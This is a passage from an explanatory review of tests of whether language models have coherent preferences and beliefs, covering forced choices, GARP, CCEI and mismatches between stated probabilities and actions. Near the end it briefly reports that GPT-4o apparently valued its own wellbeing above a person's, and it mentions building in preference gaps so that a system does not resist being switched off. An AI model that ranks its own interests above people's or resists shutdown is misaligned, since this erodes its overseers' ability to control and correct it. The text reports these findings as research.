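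The passing rate is also an imperfect measure of consistency, because a model can pass by giving the same answer at all seven steps. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of the sequences never dropped, but only 58.0% had a statistically significant upward trend. Giving the same answer throughout is reasonable if the outside statement is much better or worse than everything on the ladder, but less so if the model is ignoring the improvements. The results by subject are even weaker evidence. Ajayi and colleagues report that models did poorly on religion, but that result comes from only one ladder.

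### Can forced choices reveal incomplete preferences?

Neither study let the model decline to compare two options. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options and so answer indecisively. An agent with a preferential gap, which neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, can also answer decisively when it has to choose.

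Forced choices can still provide evidence of a gap. Take the Fabergé egg and the wedding album from Thornley's example, and add a second version of each that comes with a dollar. Suppose a language model always takes the dollar when choosing between two eggs or two albums, but chooses either egg over either album half the time. In Mazeika and colleagues' statistical model, an even split requires equal mean utilities, so all four options would need the same mean. But then the language model would also have to be indifferent to the extra dollar, so no set of utilities fits these choices. A test with only one egg and one album would have recorded the language model as indifferent.

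A gap might also explain some of the reversals on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders. A model with a gap between the holiday and both generators could choose the decent generator over the holiday, and the holiday over the excellent generator, without preferring the option it chose in either case. Ajayi and colleagues interpret these choices as a cycle in the model's preferences.

Forced choices can't rule out gaps, though. A model that has a gap but always takes the egg makes the same choices as an agent that prefers the egg. A better test would give the model one object and offer it the other plus a dollar in exchange. If it refused the swap whichever object it started with, either it has a gap or it favors whatever it already owns. The low selling prices that Tak and colleagues found make the second explanation less likely.

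### Two shopping trips that no utility function explains

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage concern preferences over every possible lottery or act, but a tester sees only a finite number of choices. Andrews therefore recommends theorems that give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite set of choices to fit a theory. If the choices meet these conditions, no other test of the same choices could show a conflict with the theory.

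For purchases, the condition is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that it likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second cost less, the purchase reveals a strict preference for the first. GARP forbids any cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one.

Suppose a purchasing program spends $100 a month on processor hours and storage.

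| Month | Price per hour | Price per unit of storage | Purchase | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $1 | $2 | 20 hours, 40 units | $80 |
| April | $2 | $1 | 40 hours, 20 units | $80 |

In March the program could have bought the April bundle and had $20 left, so it must prefer the March bundle. By the same reasoning, its April purchase shows that it prefers the April bundle. Together, the two choices violate GARP. With the same money, the program could have bought 40 hours and 30 units in March and 30 hours and 40 units in April, for a total of 70 of each instead of 60.

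Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains them. The proof uses a number u for the utility of each bundle and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar in each month. For the two purchases, these would have to satisfy

u(April) − u(March) ≤ λ(March) × (80 − 100),

u(March) − u(April) ≤ λ(April) × (80 − 100).

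Adding the two lines gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, so no such utilities exist.

### How large is the violation?

The usual measure is the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). It counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the money the agent spent. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the violation disappears. In the example, the $80 bundles create a violation for any e above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. This means that whatever well-behaved utility function we attribute to the program, there was a month in which it could have done as well with almost 20% less money (*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, 2024).

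The index depends on which budgets the tester offers. If prices had stayed the same in April and the program had received more money, it couldn't have violated GARP as long as it spent everything. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, constructs a case where the index fails to detect that an agent's preferences have become less stable. When a bundle costs exactly as much as the agent spent, the index can also be 1 even though the purchases violate GARP. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this last problem if the agent always spends its whole budget.

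In an early test, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in tasks about risk, time, food and sharing money with others. Its average CCEI was almost perfect, above 0.997 in all four tasks, and higher than that of human subjects. Random choices scored lower than both GPT-3.5 and the human subjects, so the tests could detect at least some inconsistency.

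That result is now mainly of historical interest, and it did not show that GPT-3.5 had sensible preferences. An agent that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP perfectly, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. Andrews also notes that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. He cites a later finding by Wen that giving a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made its purchases much less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model and its version, and the subject.

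### One set of beliefs and one set of utilities

An agent might have coherent credences and satisfy GARP, yet make choices that no combination of beliefs and utilities explains. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found a necessary and sufficient condition for a finite set of investments to maximise expected utility under some probability function and some concave utility function.

Suppose a program can buy tickets that pay $3 if a server is faulty and tickets that pay $3 if it is healthy.

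| Round | Price of "faulty" | Price of "healthy" | "Faulty" tickets bought | "Healthy" tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | $1 | $2 | 30 | 50 |

With concave utility, each extra ticket of the same kind is worth no more than the one before. Buying more "faulty" tickets at equal prices therefore makes sense only if the probability of a fault is at least 1/2. In round 2, buying more "healthy" tickets at twice the price makes sense only if the server is at least twice as likely to be healthy as faulty, which requires the probability of a fault to be at most 1/3, so no single probability satisfies both conditions.

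But the purchases satisfy GARP. The round 2 bundle would have cost $80 in round 1, when the program spent only $60, so buying the round 1 bundle doesn't show that the program prefers it to the round 2 bundle. The joint test finds an inconsistency that a test of preferences alone would miss, and the tester doesn't have to ask for a credence.

In August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes close by asking models to choose between pairs of portfolios and testing whether a single utility function fits their choices. But its prompts state each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, so the models don't have to form their own beliefs about the returns.

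### Do stated beliefs explain what models choose?

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues (2026) instead compared models' choices in medical diagnosis with the probabilities the models reported. They tested whether a model's reported probability captures everything about a case that affects its choice. Suppose a model gives two servers the same 0.3 probability of a fault but consistently restarts only the one whose log records overheating. The log must then be affecting the choice in a way that the 0.3 doesn't capture.

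Models often failed this test, although a higher stated risk usually made them more likely to act. The failures were small for the strongest models. Yamin and colleagues allowed for any utilities and some randomness in the choices, so unusual attitudes to the outcomes can't easily explain the failures.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar mismatch. Capable models gave informative probabilities but didn't always act on them as the prompt instructed. Weaker models switched actions at different probabilities depending on how the prompt described the same decision. The paper concludes that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, because their actions vary systematically across descriptions, but may not store those beliefs as probabilities.

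In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss play simple matrix games, a version of poker, and a game in which players try to identify an impostor. They trained probes to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the models' internal activity. The probes' answers were usually more accurate than the models' own, and acting optimally on the probes' answers would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games.

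This doesn't prove that the models ignored their own beliefs, because a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the internal activity towards particular beliefs, the models' actions changed only slightly. Some mistakes may not involve beliefs. In one of the matrix games they describe, action B has a higher payoff than action A whatever the opponent does, so a player can choose correctly just by reading the payoffs.

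The mismatch also makes it harder to infer a model's utilities. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates them from a model's choices and stated probabilities, but notes that the same choice can fit different utilities, depending on the model's beliefs. Suppose a model gives a fault a probability of 0.1 and then restarts the server, which loses 10 units of utility. Its choice makes sense only if losing data would lose at least 100 units. If the probability that actually guided the choice was 0.25, a loss of 40 units would be enough.

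### Should developers train models to satisfy the axioms?

Andrews's proposed training penalty on incoherent credences could be adapted to choices. For purchases, the penalty could be 1 minus the CCEI, which is 0.2 for the purchasing program. A developer could also describe the same problem in several ways, count choices that change with the wording as inconsistencies, and have another model look for problems that expose them.

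The easiest way for a model to reduce the penalty may be to split every budget equally, which wouldn't necessarily improve its choices. Some of Dragonevskiy's models similarly learned to give every statement a probability near 0.5.

The penalty also would not correct bad aims. When Mazeika and colleagues used their fitted utilities to compare human lives, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. An agent could hold these values with perfect consistency, and training a model to be more consistent might make it apply them more reliably. To change the values, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. That requires deciding whose preferences to use, which Andrews's penalties are designed to leave open.

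A penalty can also remove behaviour that a developer wants to keep. A program with a preferential gap between more processing and more storage could make both purchases in the GARP example without acting against its preferences in either month. Penalising the violation would push it to rank the bundles. That would be a mistake if the developer had built in gaps to keep the system from resisting being switched off. Andrews points to finite tests that allow ambiguity aversion, and a developer who wants it could use them in place of the joint test of beliefs and utilities. The developer therefore has to decide which departures from expected utility to accept before choosing a penalty.
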